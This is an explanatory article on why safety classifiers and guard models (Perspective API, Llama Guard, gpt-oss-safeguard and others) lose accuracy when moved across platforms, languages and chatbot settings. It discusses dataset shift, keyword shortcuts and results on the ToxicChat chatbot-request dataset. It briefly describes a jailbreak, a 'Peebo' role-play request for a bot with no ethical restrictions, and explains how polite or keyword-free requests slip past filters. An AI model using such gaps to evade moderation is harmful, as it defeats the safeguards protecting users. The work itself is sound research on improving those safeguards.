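# Why safety classifiers transfer poorly across platforms, languages and dialogue settings

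## What a safety classifier does and what can change when it is moved

A safety classifier is a model that labels or scores a piece of text for whether it is harmful or breaks a policy. News sites and social networks use safety classifiers to filter comments. AI companies use them to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots reply. A guardrail is the whole deployed filter, which consists of the classifier, a cut-off between acceptable and unacceptable scores, and the action taken when a text's score is unacceptable.

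A safety classifier usually learns from labeled examples, which are called its source. The texts it classifies in use are called its target. The two often differ. For example, a company may train a filter on English newspaper comments and then run it on chatbot requests in Swahili. Accuracy tends to fall after a move like this.

### One message through a guardrail

Suppose a player in an online game types "I'll kill you if you pick that character again". *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on an open classifier from the French company Mistral AI, describes its pipeline closely enough to follow the message through. The operator's software puts three fields into a prompt. An instruction field describes the setting and how strict to be. A query field holds one yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" A document field holds the player's message. The model processes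 the prompt once and computes a raw number, called a logit, for each word it could produce next. The software keeps only the logits for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes were 1.2 and z_no were 0.4, the score would be 0.69. Shieldstral's cut-off is 0.5, so the guardrail would flag the message. With a cut-off of 0.8, the same message would pass.

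The classifier only outputs a score. The operator decides whether to block the player's message, send it to a human moderator or let it through, and may set one cut-off for review and a higher one for automatic blocking.

Some guardrails chain several models together. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content and a slower reasoning model to review only that content. Sometimes the slower check runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the check finds a problem. Chaining the models saves a lot of computing, but a text that the first classifier misses never reaches the second model, so OpenAI tunes the first stage to miss as little as possible.

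### From comment filters to guard models

The earliest filters matched keywords. In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from signing up for the internet service because the town's name contains an offensive four-letter word (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*). Keyword lists can catch swearing but not subtler expressions of hate (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*). Researchers began to treat hate speech detection as a machine-learning task in the early 2010s.

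That work produced **toxicity classifiers**, which are built to detect rude, abusive or hateful language. They are trained mostly on public posts. The datasets that Yin and Zubiaga list come from Twitter, Wikipedia, Facebook and the comment pages of news sites. Crowd workers or experts labelled the posts, and the labels differ between datasets. One uses "racism" and "sexism", another uses "toxic" and "insult", and a third uses "attacking". A common method was to fine-tune BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google, on one of these datasets. The classifier then takes a post and returns a label.

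The best-known toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 after working with Wikimedia on abusive comments. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Perspective's models learned from 38 million records and cover 18 languages, and the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Perspective takes only a sentence or short text, with no information about who is speaking, to whom, or what came before. It scored only the first 501 characters. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators required only one of these conditions.

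Developers of large language models then adopted Perspective. Of the 223 papers that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by use, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and 61 used it to evaluate the models. But chatbots needed filters for dangerous requests and answers as well as for insults, and a request for bomb-making instructions can be polite. Guard models fill this gap. They are language models tuned or prompted to judge the prompts sent to another language model and the responses it gives.

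Many guard models work from **a fixed list of harm categories**. Developers draw up the list, collect examples for each category and fine-tune a language model on them. The guard model receives a user's prompt, alone or with the response, and classifies it as safe or unsafe, usually naming the category. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are the standard examples. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested a version of Llama Guard with 14 categories and a version of ShieldGemma with 4.

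Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also receive written definitions of their categories in the prompt, so an operator could in principle replace them with new ones. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*. On a test set with categories familiar from training, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.77. On financial-services risks, with the new categories written into the prompt, it reached 0.65. The ordinary Llama model of the same size, without safety fine-tuning, scored 0.83 on the familiar categories and 0.81 on the new ones. Harder test data would have lowered both models' scores, so the more likely explanation is that fine-tuning made Llama Guard dependent on the categories it was trained on. The problem is not universal, since IBM's Granite Guardian lost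 only 0.02 in the same comparison.

Newer guard models take **a policy at the time of use**. As OpenAI explains, an ordinary classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from which examples the annotators marked as unsafe. If the policy changes, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and the content to check, and produces a chain of reasoning followed by a conclusion. It is an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts on policy-labelling tasks. DynaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Alibaba's Qwen3, also has no fixed list of categories.

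Shieldstral is another newer model that relies heavily on the kind of data used to train older ones. Of its roughly 54.1 million training samples, 45.2 million are text from public datasets, including toxicity and hate speech collections. The developers turned every label into the answer to a yes/no question. They also paired the same harmful text with two similar questions, one that it matches and one that it does not, so that the model could not answer correctly just by detecting that the text was unsafe.

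These models compute a function of the content x and the active policy P, which *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on another policy-taking guard model, writes as f(x, P). If the policy does not mention a risk, the model may therefore label that risk safe. Following a policy is also hard. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the human labels for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3 per cent of inputs. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

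### What is in use in late 2026

Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not provide direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

The clearest evidence that guard models are used in practice comes from companies describing their own products. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that Safety Reasoner checked outputs from its image generator and its video product Sora 2, and was part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. In some launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of total computing power. Mistral AI released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026 (*Introducing Shieldstral*). Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that the company built it to screen its own fine-tuning data and to moderate inputs and outputs in its agent Vibe.

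Most of the others are models that anyone can download, so their developers' pages are better evidence of what is available than of who uses it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, introduced in September 2025, sorts prompts and responses by risk level and category (Qwen, 2025). NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* has 23 categories and supports nine languages. Since November 2025, NVIDIA has also offered a smaller guard model that can reason before it answers (*nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*). Granite Guardian falls between the families because IBM trained it on a set list of risks but users can prompt it to look for others, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. The newest is PolicyLM, from October 2026, a small model that takes a policy and returns scores for several categories at once. Ponak and colleagues describe it as fast enough for live chat,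 where generative models had been too slow.

### Counting the mistakes

Harsh and colleagues tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English texts, 54.7 per cent of which carried the label "unsafe". For every 100 texts, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard produced these counts (rounding takes the total slightly over 100):

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46.0 | 8.8 |
| Harmless | 20.9 | 24.4 |

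Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 46.0 out of 66.9, or 0.69. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags, here 46.0 out of 54.8, or 0.84. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.76. The harmonic mean is low if either number is low, so a model that flags almost nothing has a low F1. A model that flags everything has a low F1 only where harmful texts are rare; on this benchmark its F1 would be 0.71, not far below Qwen3Guard's. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless* texts that the model flags, here 20.9 out of 45.3, or 0.46.

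All of these numbers depend on where the cut-off is set. Qwen3Guard has three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and in the table, "controversial" counts as a flag. When Harsh and colleagues let controversial texts pass instead, recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.47 and precision rose from 0.69 to 0.89. With the lower recall, the same model would have ranked tenth of 14 on that measure instead of first.

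Average precision, or AUPRC, evaluates a classifier's scores without requiring a single cut-off. A researcher lowers the cut-off step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. A perfect ranking gives 1. Random scores give the prevalence, the share of texts that are harmful, which would be about 0.55 on this benchmark but 0.01 on a platform where one text in a hundred is harmful. An average precision of 0.6 would therefore be impressive on that platform but barely better than chance on this benchmark.

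### Covariate, prior and concept shift

Let x be a text and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting each combination of text and label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference in this distribution between training and use; another common name is distribution shift. They split the joint distribution in two ways:

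P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first version combines how common each text is with how likely a given text is to be harmful. The second combines how common harm is with what harmful and harmless texts look like. Each type of shift changes one factor in a version and leaves the other unchanged.

**Covariate shift** changes the distribution of texts, P(x), but not the rule linking text to label, P(y|x). New slang is a common example. When teenagers start using an insult that appears nowhere in the training data, anyone who knows the word agrees that it is an insult, but the classifier has to label texts unlike any it learned from. A classifier that had learned the rule for every possible text would not need retraining, but real classifiers learn it only for the kinds of text in their training data.

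**Prior shift** changes P(y) but not P(x|y). If a classifier trained on data that are half abusive is moved to a gardening forum where one message in a thousand is abusive, its precision drops because abuse is much rarer, even though the abuse looks the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift and give the example of a disease outbreak, which changes how many people have the disease but not its symptoms. Prior shift also changes what a score means, because an ambiguous message is more likely to be harmless where abuse is rare. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated on two samples that differ in this way.

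**Concept shift** changes P(y|x) itself. The same joke about religion passes without comment in one country and counts as a serious offence in another. Differences in written policy can have the same effect. *Shieldstral* gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but could do harm on a mental-health platform. More data of the same kind cannot fix this. If the text is the only input, the classifier returns the same score in both places, and the resulting decision is wrong in one of them.

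In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, about 85 per cent of the texts have labels derived from Perspective scores, with anything above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's precision was 0.97 when the threshold was set at 0.3 but 0.34 when it was set at 0.7, even though the texts and the model's answers were the same. The figures in the table above therefore partly measure how closely Qwen3Guard agrees with Perspective, an older classifier with its own definition of toxicity.

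Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 also cut the share of unsafe texts from 90.6 to 24.5 per cent, so someone who looked only at the counts might have mistaken the change for a prior shift.

Real moves between settings are harder to categorize. Moreno-Torres and colleagues apply covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, as in fraud detection, and prior shift to problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Moderation resembles both, because an annotator reads a text and then picks a label, while a person who wants to hurt someone starts with that intention and then writes the text. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also thought that cases where both factors change at once were rarer than the others, and considered them impossible to solve.

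When a safety classifier is moved, it is probably normal for several things to change at once. *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats a platform's moderation policy, its user base and the political climate as a hidden common cause of both how people write and whether a post counts as hateful. A company that moves its filter from a strictly moderated news site to a loosely moderated chat app will probably encounter new vocabulary, a different amount of abuse and a different idea of what is acceptable, all at the same time.

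A fall in F1 after such a move does not show which of these changes caused it, and unlabelled data from the new platform may not be enough to find out. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a theoretical study of how to estimate the share of each class in new data, finds that under its assumptions prior shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone. Telling them apart requires additional information, such as a sample of newly labelled target texts or good reason to believe that one of the factors has not changed.

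When texts from both the source and the target are labelled, a statistical test can help show whether accuracy fell because the mix of texts changed or because the rule linking text to label changed. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) applied such a test to a toxicity classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using reader comments from the Civil Comments platform. It found strong evidence that a change in the mix of texts had reduced accuracy by more than 5 per cent for a sizeable group of comments, and no evidence of a change in the rule (p = 0.83). The comments in this group dealt more often with politics, society, race and identity. But the source and target came from the same dataset, which used a single definition of toxicity, so there was little reason to expect the rule to change, whereas it might change when a company takes its filter to another country.

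## Moving a classifier from one social platform to another

Researchers use **cross-dataset testing** to measure how well a toxicity classifier works on new data. They train it on one part of dataset A, then test it on a held-out part of A and on dataset B, which other people collected and labelled. Repeating this for every pair of datasets produces a matrix of scores, with same-dataset results on the diagonal and cross-dataset results everywhere else.

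Most of these tests use macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, such as hateful and not hateful. A small class therefore counts as much as a large one. A "point" of F1 is one hundredth.

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, fine-tuned BERT on three collections of tweets and classified each tweet as abusive, offensive or normal. The collections were Founta and Davidson, each named after its lead researcher, and AbuseEval, a relabelled version of the OLID collection.

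| Trained on | Tested on AbuseEval | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Davidson | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Founta | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Across its row, the classifier trained on Davidson drops from 0.75 on Davidson's own test set to 0.48 on AbuseEval. But AbuseEval is a harder test in general, since even a classifier trained on it scores only 0.63. Comparing scores within a column accounts for this, because every classifier in a column is tested on the same tweets. Classifiers trained on a different collection score 9 to 29 points lower than the one trained on the collection being tested. All three collections come from Twitter, so these losses occurred without any change of platform.

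### The size of the fall

The 2021 review by Yin and Zubiaga collects the first such tests. Neural networks from before BERT lost more than 30 points when researchers moved them between Twitter hate speech datasets. Some of their scores on the original datasets had been too high. The review describes work by Arango and colleagues, who re-examined two leading classifiers and found a mistake in each. The developers of one had extracted features from the training and test data together. The developers of the other had duplicated examples before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could appear in both the training and test sets. BERT did somewhat better, losing between 2 and 30 points across four Twitter datasets. The small losses tended to occur between similar datasets. For instance, classifiers transferred well between Founta and OLID, whose creators had used similar search terms.

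*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023) reports a larger cross-dataset comparison, with 13 datasets converted to a common format and only English tweets kept. One classifier, trained on a dataset about sexism, scored 0.87 on held-back tweets from that dataset. It scored 0.52 on another dataset whose hateful tweets are also mostly sexist. Random guessing would score a little under 0.5.

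Shahi and Majchrzak (2025) point out in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* that research on a single platform does not guarantee performance on others. In *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection*, Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) tested how well classifiers transfer between Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. One of them, HateBERT, is a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. It scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on the platform it was fine-tuned on and between 0.51 and 0.69 on the others, an average gap of 28 points.

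In most of those moves, the platform and the labelling project changed together. Gab and Twitter are the exception, because both sets of posts come from HateXplain. HateBERT still scored 23 points lower on Twitter when trained on Gab than when trained on Twitter, and 26 points lower in the opposite direction. So a shared labelling scheme is not enough to make a classifier transfer. Part of the loss is probably due to prior shift, though, since 76 per cent of the Gab posts are hateful, compared with 27 per cent of the tweets.

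### Keyword shortcuts

Offensive language makes up less than 3 per cent of social media content, so annotators who labelled random posts would spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. According to the 2021 review, every existing social media dataset had therefore been built with a boosted share of harmful posts, most often by searching for certain words or for users suspected of posting hate. Davidson's team searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online list of slurs, and added other tweets by the users they found. Founta's team drew a random sample, then used word lists and negative sentiment to select more tweets. OLID's creators searched for less direct phrases, such as "you are" and "gun control".

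These choices affect what a classifier can get away with learning. In their 2022 paper, Yin and Zubiaga counted the tweets in each class that contain any of 1,532 slurs or 298 swear words. Their counts make it possible to work out how a very crude filter would do, one that flags every tweet with a listed word and passes everything else:

| Dataset | Abusive or offensive tweets flagged | Normal tweets flagged |
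|---|---|---|
| Founta | 82% | 8% |
| AbuseEval | 32% | 6% |
| Davidson | 99.8% | 96% |

The crude filter would correctly classify 89 per cent of the tweets in Founta. A classifier that learns to look for swear words will therefore do well in training and on Founta's test set. On AbuseEval, the same approach would miss two thirds of the harmful tweets. On Davidson, it would be close to useless because 99 per cent of the tweets contain a word on the filter's list.

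BERT can learn more than a word list, but it made the same kinds of mistakes that a word list would. It tended to label tweets without keywords as normal, whichever dataset it was trained on. It also flagged harmless swearing, most often when trained on Founta, the dataset where keywords and labels are most strongly correlated.

Suppose a simple classifier gives every post a starting total of −2, adds 1.5 for "shit" and 2 for "bastard", and converts the total t into a score with 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). It flags posts that score above 0.5.

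- "Families like that don't belong on our street. Someone should make sure they get the message." No word here carries any weight, so the total stays at −2 and the score is 0.12. The classifier misses a threat.
- "Holy shit, you passed! Drinks are on me, you clever bastard." The total is 1.5 and the score is 0.82. The classifier flags a message of congratulation.

Both errors could be rare on the training dataset but would become common on a neighbourhood forum where people are hostile in polite language, or in a group chat where friends routinely swear at each other.

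Names of groups, such as "gay" and "woman", can push a harmless post over the cut-off just as swear words can, according to the 2021 review. A support forum for gay teenagers would be full of such words. Other words are missing from the training data or mean something different there. Some users have turned "Skype", "Google" and "banana" into code words for groups they hate. In a comparison of several classifiers, cited in the review, rare or unknown words appeared in 30 per cent of the missed posts from Wikipedia and 43 per cent of those from Twitter.

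An obvious response is to collect data without a list of slurs. Kulkarni, Masud and colleagues did this in *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) to build GOTHate, a dataset of 51,367 tweets in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two. They searched for seven political topics, including Brexit and India's demonetisation, and labelled what they found. The hateful and neutral tweets contained similar words. Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when words are equally frequent in two sets of texts, was 0.12 between these classes in GOTHate, compared with 0.35 in Davidson.

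A simple classifier based on short word sequences reached a macro F1 of 0.39 on GOTHate and 0.66 on Davidson. The comparison is slightly unfair because GOTHate has four classes and Davidson has three. Adding a lexicon of hateful words to a multilingual BERT did not improve its results on GOTHate.

Kulkarni and colleagues expected that training on GOTHate, which was collected more carefully, would also help with transfer. It helped slightly, but transfer remained poor. They trained the simple classifier on GOTHate and tested it on two other datasets with Indian content. It ranked a random hateful post above a random harmless one 61 per cent of the time on one and 65 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 50. When they trained it on each of those datasets and tested it on GOTHate, the figures were 51 and 55 per cent.

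### Authors, topics and definitions

A classifier can also learn to recognise who is writing. In the Waseem dataset, another early collection of tweets, two users wrote 65 per cent of the hate speech, and their tweets appear in both the training and test sets. Arango and colleagues showed that two leading classifiers had overfitted to these two users, which improves results on the Waseem test set but doesn't help on other data.

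Topics cause a similar problem. The words most strongly associated with hate speech in the Waseem dataset include "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets were about sports. A classifier that learned this association might flag harmless posts on any football forum. The groups attacked also differ between platforms. In the data that Sheth and colleagues compared, hate on YouTube and Reddit was more often about gender, and hate on Twitter and Gab was more often about race.

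Besides containing different texts, datasets can label the same text differently, even when the labels have the same name. Waseem's guidelines count a tweet as hateful if it uses a sexist or racial slur, while Davidson's told annotators that a word, however offensive, was not enough to make a tweet hateful. The Basile dataset covers only hatred of women and immigrants, so an antisemitic tweet could be labelled hateful in Founta but not in Basile. This is called concept shift, and it limits how high away scores can go, because even a classifier that had learned Founta's definition perfectly would get some Basile labels wrong. Disagreement between annotators using the same guidelines lowers the limit further.

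In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how much a classifier's performance drops when the dataset changes with how much it drops when the language changes. They trained a multilingual BERT on OLID and tested it on MLMA, a dataset of English, French and Arabic tweets. They used the drop on the English tweets to measure the effect of changing datasets, then subtracted it from the drops on the French and Arabic tweets to get the effect of changing languages. Changing datasets had a much larger effect than changing languages.

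However, it combines several causes. About two thirds of the tweets in OLID are inoffensive, compared with 12 per cent of the English test tweets from MLMA. To make the labels match, Ren and colleagues also had to count MLMA tweets as offensive unless their only label was "normal".

### A case where little was lost

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) reports much smaller losses. The researchers collected 1.18 million conversations in two datasets, one around five American news outlets and one around candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. Their models used the first replies in a conversation to forecast whether the rest would be more toxic than usual for conversations that began that way. When they trained a model on one dataset and tested it on the other, accuracy fell by about 1.7 to 6.2 points. For forecasts of whether a particular user's next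 reply would be toxic, it fell by less than one point.

Most of the factors that usually differ between datasets were the same here. Both datasets came from Twitter, covered overlapping months, and were largely about politics. The researchers selected conversations by the accounts involved, not by keyword. Perspective API labelled all the tweets with the same cut-off, so the definition of toxicity could not differ. Both test sets had equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic cases, which rules out prior shift.

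The models also had a different task, forecasting toxicity, and they relied mostly on the structure of the conversation, such as who had replied to whom and which participants followed each other. Slang and swear words affected them only through the toxicity scores of earlier tweets.

The models that forecast the course of a whole conversation also had only a small advantage over guessing. They were right 61 to 64 per cent of the time in the setting they were trained on, where guessing would be right half the time. A loss at the top of the range is substantial relative to that advantage. The study is good evidence that transfer is easier when the platform, the sampling and the labels stay fixed, but it provides little evidence about moving a comment filter to a new site.

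### Pooling training data

If each dataset has its own quirks, training on many at once should make any single quirk less useful to the classifier. Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested this by combining their 13 datasets. Their best classifier trained on the combined data averaged 0.71 across the test sets, compared with 0.61 for the same language model trained on the best single dataset.

The pool contained training tweets from every dataset in the average, so much of that gain is not transfer. On a dataset about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic, the score rose from 0.10 to 0.68, but the pooled classifier had been trained on about 3,000 tweets from that dataset.

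Part of the gain came from having more data. When the researchers cut the pool to the size of the single dataset, about 1,150 tweets, and balanced the two classes, the average was 0.64. By this estimate, variety and balance together added 3 points and the extra data added the rest. The only test set from outside the pool had 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful. On that set, the small balanced pool scored 0.71, the full pool 0.64 and the single dataset 0.59. With so few hateful tweets, classifying a handful differently could change this ranking.

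A fairer test of pooling leaves the target dataset out of the training data. In a 2022 experiment, Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on two of three datasets and tested it on the third. Training on both datasets instead of the better one alone raised the score by 3 points on AbuseEval and 1 on Founta, but lowered it by about half a point on Davidson. Classifiers trained on the target dataset still scored 6 to 18 points higher. Pooling more datasets might help more, but these results give no reason to expect it to close the gap.

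An operator who can label some posts from the new platform can also continue training the classifier on them, but this can damage performance on the old platform. Ren and colleagues found that continued training on a few hundred new examples reduced performance on the original task by 4 to 9 times as much as training on old and new data together. Joint training lowered performance on the original data by 3.2 to 4.1 points and raised it on the new data by 8.1 to 42.6 points. For a company that wants one filter on both platforms, mixing in the old data looks clearly better.

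### Separating hate from the platform

Two related projects tried to build classifiers that need no data from the new platform. In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) assume that hateful text tends to be negative and aggressive wherever it appears. Their classifier uses two existing models, one for sentiment and one for aggression, which stay unchanged during training. These models give each word in a post weights that roughly reflect how much it matters to sentiment or aggression. A small network merges the weights, and the classifier multiplies its own numerical representation of each word by the result, so words that signal hostility have more influence on the final label.

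The developers tested PEACE on five datasets, with posts from Gab, Reddit, Wikipedia, Facebook and a mixture of sites. They report average gains of 3 to 6 per cent over earlier methods, depending on the source. PEACE scores an average of 0.70 across all 20 transfers from one dataset to another, compared with 0.65 for the strongest alternative. When it is tested on the same dataset it was trained on, its average is 0.87, which is 17 points higher. It also made more errors on Facebook comments labelled offensive than on those labelled violent. The developers attribute this to implied hatred, which sentiment and aggression cues do not detect well. The polite threat in the invented example above would be difficult for PEACE for the same reason.

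CATCH, the method that Sheth and colleagues proposed a year later, splits the representation of each post into two parts. One part must predict which group the post attacks. The other must predict whether the post is hateful, and only this part affects the final label. Training minimises a sum of penalties:

L = L_hate + μ (L_recon + α_t L_target + α_c L_causal)

L_hate is the penalty for wrong hate labels. L_recon is the penalty for failing to reconstruct the post from the two parts together, which discourages the model from discarding information. L_target is the penalty for wrong guesses about which group is under attack. L_causal keeps the part used for the hate label close to a standard bell-shaped distribution. The constants μ, α_t and α_c set how much each penalty counts.

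The reasoning is that the platform influences which groups people attack but not what makes an attack hateful. If so, removing information about the group also removes the platform's influence. This is a strong assumption, since platforms differ in slang and in how openly people express hatred. CATCH needs training data with labels identifying the group under attack, which many datasets lack.

Averaged over the moves between Gab, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, the results were:

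| Classifier | Home | Away |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| PEACE | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| CATCH | 0.81 | 0.66 |

CATCH roughly halves the gap between HateBERT's performance on the platform it was trained on and its performance on other platforms, from 28 points to 15. But more than half of that improvement comes from CATCH scoring 8 points lower on the training platform, while it gains only between 5 and 6 points on the others. That may be a good trade for a new platform with no labelled data, but not for one that has some. PEACE's results are also discouraging, because it led HateBERT by only 1 point on other platforms in these datasets, compared with 6 in its developers' original tests.

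### Large language models

A prompted language model isn't fine-tuned on posts from one platform, so it might avoid the problem. Sheth and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few hateful and harmless examples from each platform and asked it to label further posts. Its scores were unusually even, between 0.63 and 0.67 on all four platforms. Its average was slightly below CATCH's on new platforms and 24 points below HateBERT's on HateBERT's training platform. GPT-4 avoided the large drop mainly because it never scored as high as the fine-tuned classifiers did on the platforms they were trained on.

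Fine-tuning a language model on many datasets works better than fine-tuning it on one. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) turned 36 English hate speech datasets into questions and answers and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. The resulting model, HIPPO, averaged 0.70 over 17 tasks. Versions of the same model trained separately for each dataset averaged 0.68, and GPT-5 mini, with prompting alone, averaged 0.55. HIPPO's average doesn't measure transfer to new datasets, because its training data included the training portion of every test dataset. They also report substantial improvements on domains outside the training data.

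GPT-5 mini had a weak average overall, but it came close to HIPPO on the five tasks that only require deciding whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive. It averaged 0.75 on these to HIPPO's 0.78, and on one of them it was 10 points ahead. It did far worse when it had to use a dataset's own finer categories. When sorting HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal, it scored 0.41 to HIPPO's 0.70. The most likely explanation is that the model could detect hostility well enough but had not learned where each team of researchers set the boundaries between its categories.

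Language models therefore seem to have narrowed the gap caused by unfamiliar texts more than the gap caused by different definitions. The evidence is limited because GPT-4 and GPT-5 mini are both well behind the best models of late 2026. *PersonaHate* (November 2026) still describes poor transfer between datasets as a common failure of hate speech detectors. It proposes training small classifiers entirely on synthetic posts written from the viewpoints of different invented people. The best classifier scored above 0.70 on three of four outside datasets.

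## From public posts to requests made to a chatbot

The datasets in the previous section contain text that people wrote for other people. Forum posts usually state a view, and abuse in them tends to be an insult, a slur or a threat, whereas people usually write to a chatbot because they want something from it. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, sorted the user messages in 142,808 publicly shared chatbot conversations by topic. Averaged over five chatbots, about 40 per cent of the messages asked for information and 12 per cent asked for technical help.

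A harmful request to a chatbot can be polite. Suppose a user writes, "Could you please draft a warm letter from a bank asking my grandmother to confirm her PIN?" The message contains no abusive words, and the harm lies in what the user could do with the answer. A harmless request can also be full of insults, as when a user pastes in a hateful message they received and asks how to reply.

The definition of harm may change too. Jigsaw's test of whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion has no clear meaning when the only other participant is a machine. A chatbot's operator mostly wants to know whether an answer would help someone do harm.

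### How ToxicChat was made

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well existing filters handle real requests. They randomly sampled messages that people typed into the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. They kept only the first message of each conversation, so the dataset doesn't capture harm that builds up over several turns. They also removed personal details, messages of fewer than three words and nearly all non-English messages. The final dataset has 10,166 messages.

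Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves, using a definition of undesirable content from OLID, one of the Twitter datasets in the previous section. In a trial on 720 messages, they agreed 96 per cent of the time, but chance alone would produce high agreement because only 7 per cent of the messages were toxic. Two people who each flagged 7 per cent of messages at random would agree on about 87 per cent of them.

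To save work, the researchers accepted 4,668 messages with very low Perspective API scores as non-toxic without reading them, after estimating from the trial that this would miss about one toxic message in 48. They read the rest, discussed every disagreement, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked.

The researchers labelled 7.1 per cent of the messages as toxic. They separately labelled 1.75 per cent as jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules. One user asked the chatbot to pretend to be "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions, a request containing little that a comment filter would flag.

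### Comment filters on chatbot requests

Lin and colleagues split the data into equal training and test sets and ran four existing classifiers on the human-labelled part of the test set. They used each moderation service's recommended cut-off. The figures below and the other 2023 results in this section come from the first version of the paper, a preprint from October 2023.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks flagged |
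|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 60.5% |

Perspective caught 2.7 per cent of the toxic messages, and 90.9 per cent of its flags were correct. The test half contained roughly 360 toxic messages, so Perspective flagged about eleven messages, ten of them correctly. An operator who checked only the flagged messages would have thought the filter was working very well. Part of the problem was the 0.7 cut-off, since nearly all the toxic messages in the trial scored above the much lower cut-off that the researchers used to skip easy cases.

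OpenAI's moderation service had a recall of 11.7 per cent. Its training data came mainly from social media, although OpenAI had added examples from its own products.

HateBERT, by contrast, caught most of the toxic messages, but only 6.3 per cent of its flags were correct. That is lower than the share of toxic messages in the dataset, so flagging messages at random would have been at least as precise.

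### Training the same model on different sources

These four classifiers differ in design and cut-offs as well as training data. To isolate the effect of the data, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the same language model, RoBERTa-base, on one source at a time and tested each version on ToxicChat. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

| Training data | Type of text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
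|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Requests to Vicuna | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse aimed at chatbots | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Sentences from the web | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Mixture of all sources except ToxicChat | Various | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
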